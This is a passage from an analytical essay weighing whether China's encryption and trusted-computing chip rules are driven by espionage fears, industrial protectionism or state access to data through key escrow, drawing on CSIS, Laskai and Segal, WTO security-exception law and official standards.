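The 1999 directive made commercial encryption standards a state secret, according to Segal, in *China, Encryption Policy, and International Influence*, so foreign companies that couldn't read the standards couldn't have built chips to meet them. China has since published the SM algorithms, but foreign companies had little say in later standards. TC260, the committee that writes the cybersecurity standards, began admitting foreign companies in 2016, and 16 had joined by 2018, but it didn't admit them to its encryption group. Foreign participants told CSIS that the committee accepts their comments only if the comments pose no real obstacle to its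 plans. When they do, the committee can move the matter to a closed group, as it did with the dispute over compatibility between the TPM and its Chinese versions.

The companies that help draft the standards gain from this. Nationz, Legend and Tongfang helped draft the 2012 test standard for the TCM, so they would have known what the tests would require before any foreign competitor did. The European company has to design a second version of its chip just for China.

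A product also needed a certificate from a state body, and a domestic rival can keep selling while a foreign company waits for one. CSIS worries that officials could delay certificates to put pressure on a foreign government. In June 2018, within days of the US announcing 25% tariffs, China named the 22 organisations that would test and certify network equipment. CSIS suspects this was retaliation, but the catalogue of products to be tested had come out a year earlier, so China needed to name testers anyway.

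The 1999 directive allowed only state-designated organisations to make or sell encryption products. A foreign company might therefore need a Chinese partner, as it would have under WAPI, the wireless standard that China tried to impose in 2003 through eleven licensed Chinese vendors. The partner could earn fees and might learn about the foreign company's technology.

Officials enforcing the MLPS could also demand a significant portion of a product's source code. If the code reached a Chinese competitor, it could save that competitor years of development. The demand is much easier to document than what officials do with the code, and fear of back doors could also explain why they ask for it. Yang Min's complaint that Microsoft would no longer show its code suggests that Chinese experts found access reassuring.

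Finally, for systems at MLPS level three and above, the bank had to rely mainly on technology with "indigenous intellectual property rights", so even a certified foreign chip started at a disadvantage.

China has abolished much of this system, at least on paper, including the approvals for making and selling commercial cryptography and the power to demand source code. The 2018 draft of MLPS 2.0 dropped the requirement for Chinese intellectual property, although it extended the scheme to almost anyone who runs a network. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) concluded that encryption was an exception to the wider trend towards home-grown technology. This is a problem for the industrial explanation, because a government that used encryption rules mainly to protect its companies would have had no obvious reason to loosen them while tightening other rules.

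One answer is that the protection moved into procurement and the scoring of products as "secure and controllable". CSIS describes recommended standards that score processors, operating systems, office software, servers and desktops. A supplier scores higher if it can reproduce the product's whole design process, if its encryption follows Chinese rules, and if "economic and political factors" do not influence its core team and products. There is no official pass mark, so each customer decides how high a score to require.

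An American company that has to obey Washington's export controls will struggle to show that it is free of political influence, so requiring this looks designed to exclude it. But a Chinese buyer who fears that Washington will cut off its supplies would require the same thing.

### What the figures show

The best-known figure for the protected market is the Information Technology Industry Council's estimate, given in full by Segal, that the MLPS covered 60 to 70 per cent of total spending in 2010, or $35.2 to $41 billion.

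That is a lot of spending to classify as sensitive, and it included education and social services. But the United States also counts finance, healthcare and communications as critical infrastructure, so a long list isn't proof of protectionism. The estimate shows how much spending the scheme covered, not how much went to Chinese suppliers because of it. Segal notes that banks and others often ignored such rules, arguing that replacing foreign products cost too much and would make their systems less reliable. The council's members also had reason to prefer a high number, because they wanted the scheme changed.

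The banking regulator later drafted a rule requiring 75 per cent of the information technology in China's banks to be "secure and controllable" by 2019. China suspended the rule in April 2015 after foreign protests, but it affected the market anyway. According to CSIS, banks began asking suppliers whether they met the description, which had no official definition, and many Chinese suppliers began using it in their marketing. Foreign suppliers noticed an effect on their market shares. This is good evidence that the language of security helps Chinese companies sell, but weaker evidence that officials chose it for that purpose.

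Security chips are a small part of what a bank spends on computers, but they matter more to industry than that share suggests because other products have to be designed to work with them. In April 2014, *Science and Technology Daily* reported that Chinese trusted computing was still used in only a few fields, mainly because the chip, motherboard, finished computer, operating system and applications all had to work together. A new alliance intended to organise its members into a supply chain and bring the technology to market. The government's 2011–2015 plan for the information-security industry had already made trusted computing a priority.

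This was apparently the alliance that China Daily (2016) described. Sixty institutes and companies started it in 2014, and by September 2016 it had more than 180 members. The founders included China Electronics, which makes hardware, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and a research institute from the power industry, a likely customer. Shen Changxiang, who directed its science and technology steering committee, told the newspaper that developing a trusted-computing industry was key to making China a powerful cyber nation. The growth in membership shows that many organisations saw an opportunity or thought it wise to join, but not that they sold anything. Sales of TCMs and TPCMs would be much better evidence, but the trade complaints rely on figures for information technology as a whole.

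The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Preventing Deglobalization* (2016) includes economic modelling by the consultancy Rhodium Group, which estimated that cutting China's technology sector off from foreign companies would reduce the country's GDP by 1.77 to 3.44 per cent a year, or at least $200 billion on 2015 figures. The Chamber represents companies that stood to lose sales, and nobody can check the forecast, because nobody can observe how China would have grown with a more open market.

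If the estimate is even roughly right, though, it weakens the simplest version of the industrial argument, because a government interested mainly in growth wouldn't give up two or three per cent of national income to help its computer suppliers. Either the government disbelieved the estimate, or it was content to let banks and hospitals pay for the suppliers' gains, or it wanted something besides growth.

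### Whom the rules cover

In *China's long game in techno-nationalism*, Shazeda Ahmed and Steven Weber compared the Cybersecurity Law with three earlier cases of Chinese rule-making and argued that economic concerns had consistently overshadowed claims of national security. They considered whether the similarities were a coincidence, whether the rules were vague because of struggles between agencies, and whether the rules belonged to a strategy against foreign intrusion. They found that economic development best explained the pattern, although security had become more important as a secondary goal in recent years.

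According to Laskai and Segal, Ahmed and Weber pointed out that the 1999 directive regulated encryption in the commercial sector but not in government ministries. If officials had mainly feared spies, they would probably have started with the ministries, which hold the secrets spies want most. Instead they regulated a market that Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Cisco dominated and in which China wanted its own companies to grow.

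This inference fails if the ministries already had rules of their own. Laskai and Segal note that separate systems and suppliers handle encryption for military and Party documents, and that very little about them is public. The directive covered "commercial" encryption, as its title states, and the Cryptography Law still regulates the protection of state secrets separately. So the directive probably doesn't mention ministries because other rules covered them, not because they were neglected. This is uncertain because Laskai and Segal were describing the arrangements in 2019, and a ministry's ordinary office computers in 1999 may have had little protection of any kind.

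Ahmed and Weber could still ask why a government afraid of spies would regulate the encryption that ordinary businesses use. An economic motive could explain it, but so could a desire to be able to read citizens' and companies' messages.

Later rules cover different buyers. The MLPS applied to state affairs, tax and customs as well as banks and schools. The procurement standards for processors almost reverse the 1999 pattern, since they bind Party and government bodies but let other public buyers opt out. By Ahmed and Weber's reasoning, this would suggest a security motive. But industrial policy might well start with government offices too, because they are the customers a state can most easily order to buy Chinese products, so a rule's coverage is weak evidence for either motive.

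The wording and timing of the MLPS are better evidence for the economic explanation. It called for Chinese intellectual property. Owning a patent determines who collects royalties and doesn't ensure that a chip is free of back doors, although a company that owns its design does at least know what is in it. Qu and Zhou date China's emphasis on indigenous innovation to 2006–2015, after a period when the state built up an infant information industry with grants, tax breaks and government purchases. They say that balancing development against security became central only from 2016. The MLPS appeared in 2007, early in the push for indigenous innovation and six years before the Snowden leaks.

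### What trade law asks of a security claim

Trade lawyers have a more formal way to ask whether a security claim shelters industrial policy. Qu and Zhou apply it to China's rules on data, but the main treaty article covers goods, including chips. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a WTO member to break its trade commitments to protect its "essential security interests". WTO panels have interpreted the article in four disputes, all of which turned on a clause about action taken in war or another "emergency in international relations". A government that relies on this clause has to satisfy three conditions:

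1. It must accept review. A panel decides whether the circumstances that the clause requires exist, so the government can't simply declare that they do.
2. It must show an emergency of the utmost gravity, at or near a breakdown in relations. The armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine qualified, as did the rupture between Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The world glut of steel and the tensions over Hong Kong's national security law did not.
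3. It must act in good faith, which means that the measure needs a plausible connection to the security interest. This bar is low, and a measure fails only if it is remote from that interest or unrelated to it.

Imagine that a foreign government challenged the rule that operators of critical infrastructure may use only approved algorithms, and that a panel found the rule to be in breach of a commitment. China could easily show a plausible connection to security. It would probably fail to show an emergency, because a standing risk of espionage isn't a breakdown in relations. Qu and Zhou make the same point about cyberattacks, noting that the clause has no room for a threat that is possible but not imminent. A completely sincere security measure could therefore fail the test. (The processor rules for government offices might never face it, since the GATT largely exempts goods that governments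 buy for their own use from its ban on favouring domestic products.)

Some newer agreements are much more permissive. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada drops the list of circumstances, so a government need only consider a measure necessary and act in good faith. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China, adds an exception for protecting critical public infrastructure. A Chinese rule might therefore be unlawful at the WTO but lawful under the Asia-Pacific agreement, even though its motive would be the same.

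Qu and Zhou want negotiators to use the "targeting rule", an idea from economics, which means identifying the risk a government wants to reduce and then asking whether its measure deals with that risk at the source. They don't apply the rule to security chips, but doing so is easy. If the risk is a back door in a foreign chip, evaluating the processor's design addresses it fairly directly. A rule about algorithms doesn't, and a rule about who owns the intellectual property is even less direct.

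Qu and Zhou find little evidence that China has used data security to help its own companies. Of the 25 companies that reportedly passed its security assessments for sending data abroad in 2023, only 10 were Chinese. They add that China doesn't need security as a cover for industrial policy, since it can use subsidies. But they warn that vague definitions and secretive reviews leave room for abuse.

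That verdict doesn't apply very well to chips. A limit on sending data abroad burdens Chinese companies with foreign business as well as foreign companies, while a preference for Chinese technology puts only foreign suppliers at a disadvantage. Subsidies aren't a perfect substitute for that preference either, because the state pays for them, whereas customers bear the cost of a purchasing rule.

### Safe chips need capable chipmakers

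A defender of China's policy could accept nearly all of this evidence and still deny that security is a pretext. A state that wants security chips from its own companies must first have companies able to make them. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the maker sells ten thousand or ten million, and the army and the Party may not buy enough to cover that cost. If banks and hospitals have to buy the chips too, the maker can spread the cost over more sales and improve the next version. On this argument, buying from weak domestic suppliers now is necessary to have strong ones later, which would explain why the rules cover organisations that foreign spies have little interest in.

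Chinese decision-makers have regarded technology as intrinsically strategic since the 1950s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), and the first results of this view were mostly military. Segal's account also fits the argument. For years customers refused to replace foreign products because the Chinese ones weren't good enough. By 2016 there were close substitutes, such as Huawei for Cisco and Inspur for IBM, and the government was telling companies that they could no longer opt out.

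Ordinary protectionism could have produced the same sequence, but it should differ from a security-driven policy in what the state protects. A government building an industry for security would concentrate on chip design, manufacture and firmware. It would have much less reason to demand Chinese intellectual property across whole sectors, as the MLPS did.

The SM algorithms are hard to explain as either a security measure or protection for industry. They do little to keep back doors out, and they give Chinese companies limited protection because foreign chipmakers can implement them too. China also didn't shut out the foreign standards body completely. The Trusted Computing Group held a summit on trusted computing in Beijing in May 2016, with TC260 as co-host (Trusted Computing Group, 2016). A government that only wanted to reserve the market for its own companies would have done better to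 keep the algorithms secret, as China did under the 1999 directive.

The Chinese government may have had different companies in mind by then. Segal argues that Chinese companies expanding abroad have an interest in transparent standards, and CSIS notes that separate Chinese standards force them to build one product for home and another for export. Those separate standards cost an exporter like Huawei money but benefit a TCM maker whose customers are all in China. Helping Chinese industry could mean helping either kind of company, and publishing the algorithms helped the exporters more.

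## The case that the aim is access for the Chinese state

According to the access explanation, China wants encryption strong enough to stop criminals and foreign spies, with keys that its own police and intelligence services can obtain. Publishing the SM algorithms for anyone to check does not reduce that access, because a government that can get the keys can read what people encrypt even if the cipher has no flaws.

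In their 2021 update, Laskai and Segal write that China's looser encryption rules come with the caveat that "the government must have the key", and that Beijing requires companies to maintain back doors or key escrow. In key escrow, a third party holds a copy of a key and can use it to decrypt data.

Escrow would explain why Chinese officials have been pushing companies to encrypt more data even though the state wants to collect much of that data for surveillance, including financial transactions, biometrics and location histories. The push is partly a response to a thriving black market in personal data. Laskai and Segal recount that in 2017 two Chinese journalists found they could buy their colleagues' hotel records, bank deposits and live locations for a modest fee. Under a data-protection standard that took effect in May 2018, companies should use techniques such as encryption when they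 store or transfer personal data. With escrow, the police could get the key to this data, while a thief who stole the database would get only encrypted data.

A foreign security chip could obstruct state access to data. According to Microsoft's *Key Attestation*, a TPM can create a key pair whose private half nobody can use outside that chip. If a company in Shanghai protects its records with such a key, no third party has a copy for the police to collect, so the police need either the company's help or a flaw in the chip. A state that controlled the chip's design, or the system that issues its keys, could avoid this obstacle.

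### What companies have to do for the police

The case usually starts with the Counterterrorism Law of 2015. Its draft appeared to require companies to install back doors and report their encryption keys, and the United States objected. According to Laskai and Segal, the duty that emerged after the law took effect was to give public security and intelligence agencies technical support and help with decryption.

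If companies report their keys in advance, the state can decrypt data without telling them. Under a duty to assist, an official must approach the company, which then knows about the request and can hand over only what it can decrypt. A messaging service with end-to-end encryption, where only users' devices hold the keys, might have nothing readable to give. The draft would have left little room for such a service. Even the duty to assist makes one legally risky, and in 2019 no major Chinese app offered end-to-end encryption.

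Later laws added to this duty. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires internet operators to hand over data on request and to keep logs of users' online activity for at least six months. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 strengthened the duty to help. The Cryptography Law, however, contains no explicit provision requiring companies to decrypt data for the security services.

The laws strongly support the claim that companies must hand over data, but give weaker support to the claim that they must build in back doors or key escrow. Laskai and Segal were more careful on this point in 2019 than in 2021. In 2019 they wrote that the duty to provide access has led Chinese companies either to avoid certain types of encryption or to use it with a back door or key escrow. This seems to describe companies choosing product designs that will let them comply with police requests. Users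 may be no better off, but the state gets access without having to specify a chip.

Under the MLPS, the state comes closer to claiming encryption keys directly. Laskai and Segal write that OSCCA could enforce the scheme through unannounced inspections and access to encryption keys or protocols. An inspector might need a key only to check that a bank has set up its encryption properly, but an inspector who takes the key away can also read the bank's data.

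### Controlling a root is different from reading data

As Laskai and Segal describe them, none of these laws mentions a TCM or a TPCM. The access explanation therefore depends on whether control of the root of trust lets the state read what is on the machine. That depends on which part of the root the state controls.

Whoever sets a TPCM's policies, which come from the management centre that openEuler describes, could gain access to a server's encrypted files. Control of the policies doesn't decrypt the files, but they can approve a program that copies files once the server has decrypted them for its own use.

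The state could also obtain a disk key that the chip is meant to release only after the expected boot. The chip checks only the fingerprints that the measuring code sends it. If the state has replaced that code through a firmware update, the new code can send the fingerprints of the approved software while starting a different program, and the chip releases the key to that program. This gives real access, but the state has to get both the update and the altered software onto the machine, so it would suit an operation against a chosen target much better than mass surveillance.

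False attestation would give the state a different power. Under the National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing interface specification of trusted cryptography module* (2020), a trusted cryptography module (TCM) signs its reports with a platform identity key. The endorsement key behind it does not encrypt data, according to the *Security Configuration Guide* from H3C, a network equipment maker. The ability to certify fake chips would therefore not let a state read files on genuine machines. It could, however, expose the data of customers who check a rented server's attestation before sending it confidential files, because whoever runs an impostor server would receive those files.

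To decrypt data directly, the state needs the private encryption key, or a way to predict the random numbers that produced it. The table compares these forms of control with an ordinary legal order. The comparison is based on how the mechanisms work and doesn't imply that China has used any of them.

| What the state controls | What it can do | Can it read the owner's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Policies or firmware of a TPCM | Stop the machine or let altered software start | Only by getting spying software onto that machine |
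| The key that certifies genuine chips | Pass off an ordinary program as a real chip | Only data that someone sends to the impostor |
| A copy of a private encryption key | Decrypt what people encrypted for that key | Yes |
| The chip's random numbers | Reproduce the keys the chip generates | Yes, for those keys |
| The company, through the law | Order it to hand over data | Yes, if the company can decrypt it |

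### Two certificates, and a copy of one key

The design of China's certificate system bears directly on the third row. Digital certificates link a public key to a person, organisation or device. The Standardization Administration of China's *Specifications of cryptograph and related security technology for certificate authentication system* (2010) is a national standard for the systems that provide them to the public. It required every such system to give each user two certificates, one for signing and one for encryption, and to have both a certificate authority and a key management centre.

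A user who wanted certificates under this standard would go through roughly these steps:

1. The user applies and proves their identity. They can generate the signing key pair themselves, on a smart card or a similar device.
2. The certificate authority asks the key management centre for an encryption key pair. The centre generates these pairs in its own hardware and keeps a stock of them ready.
3. The certificate authority issues both certificates and delivers them to the user's card, together with the private encryption key.
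4. The centre keeps its own copy of the private encryption key in an encrypted database. After the certificate expires or the authority revokes it, the centre moves the key to an archive.

Now suppose a colleague sends this user a confidential message $m$. Typically the colleague's software picks a random key $k$, encrypts the message with $k$ using a fast cipher such as SM4, and encrypts $k$ with the user's public encryption key $P$. It sends both results:

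$$\text{Enc}_P(k) \,\|\, \text{SM4}_k(m)$$

The user's private key $d$ decrypts the first part to give $k$, which decrypts the second. The centre also has $d$, so anyone who intercepts the message and obtains $d$ from the centre can read it, even if SM2 and SM4 have no flaws. Because of the archive, this may still be possible years after the certificate has expired.

The standard describes how users can recover their own keys, for instance after losing the card, and how investigators can obtain a particular key when collecting judicial evidence. Investigators have to go to the centre, which checks their identity, recovers the key and loads it onto a special device. Recovery needs approval under the relevant regulations, and the centre keeps logs that its auditors can read but not alter.

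This is key escrow in the ordinary sense. The State Cryptography Administration proposed the standard and its research centre helped draft it, so the arrangement was official policy. The standard is the best documentary evidence for the state access explanation.

The design also has an innocent reason. A company whose only decryption key was on a lost smart card would lose its files, so somebody has to keep a copy. Because the signing key is separate, whoever holds the copy cannot sign in the user's name. File recovery does not explain the provision for investigators, but the procedure releases one key at a time to officials who identify themselves, which is much narrower access than a master key would give.

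### Whether the TCM works the same way

The 2010 standard covers certificate systems for the public, not security chips specifically. The TCM has a similar pair of keys, a platform identity key for signing and a platform encryption key, so it matters where the encryption key comes from.

*Functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform* (Office of Security Commercial Code Administration, a translator's name for OSCCA, 2012) is the TCM standard, and it treats two of the chip's keys differently. For the identity key, it lists commands to create a platform identity with a certificate request, then activate that identity and get its certificate. For the platform encryption key (PEK), it lists commands to create a request, get a certificate and "Import PEK Key". A chip that had generated the PEK internally would not need to import it, so an outside centre most likely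 generated the key and sent it to the chip, as in the public certificate system.

Two of the organisations that helped draft the 2012 TCM standard make that reading more plausible. The State Cryptography Administration lists a certificate company from Changchun and an engineering centre from Wuxi among the drafters. Both had also worked on the 2010 certificate standard, so they would have known the two-centre system well. The list also includes the Chinese army's National University of Defense Technology, but most of the drafters were companies that made computers or security products, so the university's presence is weak evidence of an intelligence purpose.

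A new edition replaced the 2012 standard in June 2024. In its section on key management, State Cryptographic Administration's *Trusted computing functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform* (2023) specifies where several keys come from:

- The manufacturer generates the endorsement key.
- The chip generates the platform identity key internally.
- The chip also generates the storage master key, which protects other keys, when the owner sets it up.
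- User keys may come from inside or outside the chip.

The same section has rules for loading and destroying the platform encryption key, but its list of how keys are generated omits it. The 2012 design therefore probably involves escrow of this key, but escrow is unproven under the current design.

Even if a centre held every platform encryption key, those keys alone wouldn't let it read everything a TCM protects. It could open messages and files encrypted for those keys. It couldn't recover a disk key that depended on the storage master key, because the chip generates that master key itself and never releases the secret seeds from which it derives other keys. A hidden flaw in the chip could change this, as it could in any chip. The identity key also stays inside the chip, so holding the encryption key wouldn't let the centre forge attestation reports.

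The centre also doesn't need a Chinese-made chip. It could generate a key and send it to any approved device that can import keys and run the Chinese algorithms, including one designed by a European company. So a wish for escrow can explain why China regulates key management, as it does in the 2025 rules for critical infrastructure, which require mechanisms approved by the State Cryptography Administration. But escrow is a much weaker explanation for why China prefers domestic processors or wants Chinese companies to design the chips.

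### Apple's keys moved without a Chinese chip

In January 2018 Apple announced that it would move its Chinese users' iCloud data to a Chinese company, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data. It later clarified that the encryption keys for those accounts would also go to China. According to Laskai and Segal, Apple was responding to rules on joint ventures and the Cybersecurity Law's requirement to store data in China, and its legal obligation to assist the authorities seems to have played a part. Laskai and Segal expected the move to make it easier to provide user data to the Chinese authorities.

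The transfer concerned data and keys on servers, so it didn't require a Chinese security chip in anyone's phone. An official with a lawful demand for someone's photographs and messages can go to whoever holds the data and keys in China, while an attacker trying to get them from a locked iPhone would have to defeat its security hardware.

Moving the keys to China made the people who held them subject to Chinese law, which was enough to make state access much more practical. That isn't the same as giving the keys to the government, and the case doesn't prove that Chinese officials have read any particular account.

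The most serious objection to the access explanation is that if the state can get data by ordering companies to produce it, a domestic root of trust adds little for the trouble it causes. China used its laws and the value of its market to get Apple to transfer its keys, even though Apple was a large foreign company whose customers bought its product partly for privacy. Chinese cloud companies have even less room to refuse.

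The root would still help the state in a few situations. A legal order alerts the company, which may be a problem if the company is under suspicion or might warn its own government. Some data never reaches a cloud, such as files on a laptop that only its owner can unlock. In these cases, a weakened chip could provide covert access that a legal order could not. But China would need those chips in the machines it had difficulty reading by other means, including those of foreign companies, journalists and private citizens.

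The rules are strictest for government offices, critical infrastructure and higher-grade networks, not for those machines. Ordinary commercial buyers can still choose a TPM. Banks, hospitals and power companies hold a great deal of personal data, but they already have to give it to the state on request.

The older rules fit the access explanation somewhat better. The 1999 directive applied to ordinary businesses, and the fine on Hewlett-Packard shows that officials cared about security chips in laptops. But the 2000 clarification exempted mobile phones, web browsers and most software. That covered most of the products people use to send private messages, and a government determined to read those messages would have had reason to keep regulating them.

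### The evidence a back door would leave

Proof that a particular TCM gave the Chinese state secret access would settle much of this argument. Laskai and Segal's statements about back doors and escrow are not that proof, because they concern technology companies and commercial encryption in general. The standard openly documents the command to import an encryption key, so it would be odd to call that command a hidden back door.

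A lack of proof of Chinese state access would mean less than a lack of proof does in most disputes. Hao's trap-door attack would work as well for a Chinese agency as for an American one, and the chip's owner would see nothing wrong. A Chinese laboratory that examined the design might know more, but it would be working under the government whose access was in question.

The ban on demanding source code in the 2023 Commercial Cryptography Regulations, which defenders of China's rules can cite, does little to rebut the access explanation. A government can read data by using a key, without the source code, or by finding a flaw in the source code, and the ban closes only the second route. The duty to hand over data remains, and the regulations still give the State Cryptography Administration influence over how systems manage their keys.

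The Cryptography Law is better evidence against the access explanation. A new national law on encryption would have been the obvious place to require escrow for every commercial product, but China's leaders left out an explicit duty to decrypt and loosened the rules for foreign products. Laskai and Segal note that officials can still restrict imports of encryption that "involves national security or the societal public interest". That wording is vague enough to let officials keep out products whose data the police can't read or protect a Chinese supplier, and we can't tell from the permit system which purpose they had in mind.

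### China's reply that other governments do the same

When the United States criticised the draft Counterterrorism Law, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang replied that Western countries had equivalent laws and accused the critics of double standards. The Chinese press has since compared the decryption provision in the Cybersecurity Law with Britain's 2016 surveillance law and Australia's 2018 encryption law.

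The reply has some force where companies only have a duty to assist. Many governments want companies to help them read suspects' messages, and China isn't unusual in passing a law about it. The reply is a weaker defence of the 2015 draft, if that draft did require companies to report keys in advance, because a company that answers individual requests keeps some control over what the state sees. Legal texts also can't show how easily a company can refuse an improper demand. Judging the system as a whole, Laskai and Segal conclude that people and businesses in China can't expect their data to be secure against the state.

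If every major government can compel the companies under its control to help with surveillance, as Lu Kang's reply suggests, China and the United States both have good reason to distrust each other's security chips. Lu Kang didn't draw that conclusion, but his comparison, which was meant to defend China's access to data, also supports the espionage explanation. A Chinese official could sincerely believe the comparison, want a chip that the US government can't open, and see nothing wrong with the Chinese government keeping a copy of the key.

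## The case that the motives cannot be separated

An official who fears American back doors, wants Chinese chipmakers to grow and expects the police to be able to read suspects' files can pursue all three aims in the same rule. Asking which motive is the real one may therefore be a mistake, and three separate arguments support this view. First, Chinese doctrine may treat dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger in itself, so that helping industry also protects the country. Second, the rules may be compromises between agencies with different goals. Third, the main motive may have changed since 1999, so that the answer depends on the year.

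### When dependence is the danger

Xi Jinping set out the doctrine at length in his April 2016 *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*. He called other people's control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger", and compared a company that relies on foreign components to a house on someone else's foundation, which might collapse at the first blow however large it is.

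A supplier can be dangerous without a back door, because it can stop supplying. Suppose Infineon sold China a TPM, and Chinese engineers inspected every circuit and every line of firmware and found nothing wrong. That would answer the fear of espionage, but a foreign government could still forbid the next shipment, so by Xi's reasoning the chip would remain a weakness. Only a capable Chinese supplier would remove that weakness, so money spent on creating one is spending on security.

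Xi Jinping has paired security with development since at least 2014. In February that year he called cybersecurity and "informatization", the spread of digital technology through the economy, two wings of one body, according to *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center* from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese policy texts. In April 2018, during a trade dispute with the United States, he called core technologies "important instruments of the state". At a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, he called for better domestic AI chips and software, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* translates his goal as a "self-controlled" system of basic hardware and software. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity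 Law, amended in October 2025, now requires officials to plan development and security together, according to a Japanese translation by JETRO, a trade-promotion agency.

Xi also made an industrial argument in the 2016 speech. He said that new Chinese products would naturally have a few problems, which their makers could fix while people used them, and that China would never develop without users. Applied to security chips, this means banks must buy weak domestic chips now so that makers can develop strong ones, bearing the risk in the meantime.

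Officials can draw very different rules from the doctrine, and could cite Xi's speech either to ban foreign TPMs or to license them. Xi rejected shutting out foreign technology and warned against pursuing absolute security regardless of cost. He wanted foreign technology sorted into four groups: what China could import if it was secure and controllable, what it could import and then build on, what it could develop with others, and what it had to develop alone. He didn't say which group security chips belonged in.

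The doctrine also has little to do with state access to data, because giving the police a copy of a key does not reduce China's dependence on Infineon. Access becomes part of the same aim only if "security" includes the Party's security against people inside China. Xi may well understand it that way, since in the same speech he said the state must curb the use of the internet for subversion and separatism. But then the broad meaning of "security" connects the motives, and the argument about suppliers does not help to connect them.

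### What "secure and controllable" means

The phrase "secure and controllable" shows how the doctrine turns into rules. Hunton's *China Publishes Draft Measures*, a law firm's note, traces it to the State Security Law and to guidelines for banks and telecommunications companies. Regulators used it again in early 2017, in draft rules for security reviews. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Review Takes Shape in China* lists the risks that the draft told reviewers to consider:

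- someone unlawfully controlling, disrupting or interrupting the product or service;
- problems in its development, delivery or technical support;
- someone using it to collect or process users' data illegally;
- the supplier exploiting customers' reliance on it, for instance to compete unfairly.

A back door would count as a risk of illegal control or illegal data collection. Unfair competition is normally a matter for a competition authority, and a company such as Microsoft could fail on that ground without having helped an intelligence agency. So the drafters made a supplier's market power a security problem. They didn't treat the Chinese state's access as one, because a company that hands over data under the Cybersecurity Law isn't collecting or processing it illegally.

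Later rules on these reviews took effect in June 2020. Xinhua's *Critical network product purchases subject to cybersecurity review* (2020) reports that the Cyberspace Administration issued them with 11 other agencies, and that one of its officials said they were meant to protect the supply chain of critical infrastructure. *Cybersecurity Review Measures*, by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, lists among the criteria the risk that political, diplomatic or trade factors will interrupt supply. An American server chip with a flawless design could fail the review on that criterion because Washington restricts exports.

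American restrictions make Chinese ones easier to justify. Laskai and Segal describe how China redoubled its efforts to build "self-developed, controllable" supply chains after the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019.

An official who only wants to keep out a competitor could also use a phrase this broad. Its breadth shows that the drafters did not need to separate their motives, but it does not show that nobody could.

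### Several agencies behind one rule

Many of these rules come from several agencies. For example, the Cyberspace Administration issued the rules on security assessments for cloud services jointly with the planning commission, the industry ministry and the finance ministry (New America, *Translation*, 2019). Each has different responsibilities, so a clause that looks muddled may be there because one agency insisted on it. This is mostly an inference from their duties, because Chinese agencies settle these matters in private. Laskai and Segal note that very little of the country's encryption debate takes place in public.

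Xi has complained about this kind of rivalry. He told the 2016 conference to cast off "departmental interests" that were holding back work on core technology, and cited experts who had found the same problem in data sharing.

The best-documented case involves the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration. The ministry had run the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) since 2007, and in 2017 the Cybersecurity Law gave the Cyberspace Administration a separate scheme for critical infrastructure. A large bank could easily fall under both. Laskai and Segal found in 2019 that the two agencies had still not explained how the schemes fitted together. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft regulation on critical infrastructure in July 2017 but had not finalized it by March 2021. The ministry was also revising the MLPS in a way that Laskai and Segal expected to bring it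 under the Cyberspace Administration.

While the boundary between the two security agencies was unsettled, companies could not be sure which requirements applied to them. Laskai and Segal expected them to play safe by buying encryption products from Chinese suppliers that had passed every review. The uncertainty could therefore help Chinese industry even if no one had decided to help it, which is why a rule's effects are a poor guide to its motive. Still, Laskai and Segal document an overlap and a delay but no open quarrel, and the delay may have had other causes, such as trade talks with the United States in which the definition of critical infrastructure had come up.

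Sorting the motives by agency doesn't work very well either. The State Cryptography Administration writes and enforces rules, but it also has a cryptography research institute, a testing centre and a laboratory for security chips, and it promotes Chinese encryption standards. It has its own reasons to want strong ciphers, wide use of Chinese standards and a say in how companies manage their keys.

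Some local governments also have a financial motive to protect Chinese technology companies. *China's Technology Protectionism and Its Non-negotiable Rationales*, a paper by Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, reports that central and local governments put more than $300 billion into 780 technology investment funds. Local governments invest partly because only the central government can raise taxes. Some therefore have a stake in these companies and could lose money if the market opened.

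Rivalry between agencies may matter less than it once did. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024) describes how Xi combined scattered powers into larger bodies, with the Party making policy and the state carrying it out. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) notes that the leading group on cybersecurity became a higher-ranking commission in 2018. If rivalry caused the mix of aims, later rules should be more coherent.

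The motives may be inseparable, though the agencies still share power. The French think tank Ifri (2022) still called the institutions that govern China's cyberspace a "noodle bowl". Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, as translated by CSET (2025), the cyberspace authorities coordinate the work while telecommunications regulators and the police keep their own roles. But the cryptography administration, the Cyberspace Administration and the police ministry agreed on one text for the 2025 rules on cryptography in critical infrastructure.

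### Motives that changed over time

Laskai and Segal instead ask which motive was strongest in each period. The table summarises their account, and the last column adds evidence that doesn't fit it so well.

| Period | Main measures | Strongest motive, according to Laskai and Segal | What fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | Directive No. 273; the WAPI wireless standard | Helping Chinese companies compete | Chinese leaders already knew that foreign governments could build back doors |
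| 2007–2012 | MLPS | Growing concern about foreign suppliers | The MLPS required Chinese intellectual property, which does little to keep out back doors |
| 2013–2019 | "Secure and controllable" technology; Cybersecurity Law | Security, especially after the Snowden leaks | China suspended its rule on bank technology after foreign protests |
| 2020–2021 | Cryptography Law | Growth of the digital economy, provided the state can still get the keys | The US had just blacklisted Huawei, which gave China more reason to distrust foreign suppliers |

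The evidence for the earliest period is weaker than it looks, since it rests partly on Ahmed and Weber's doubtful inference from the fact that the 1999 directive does not mention ministries. The WAPI case is stronger because the approved Chinese vendors stood to earn licence fees. Laskai and Segal also think the narrowing of the directive in 2000 probably showed that the government had no agreed aim.

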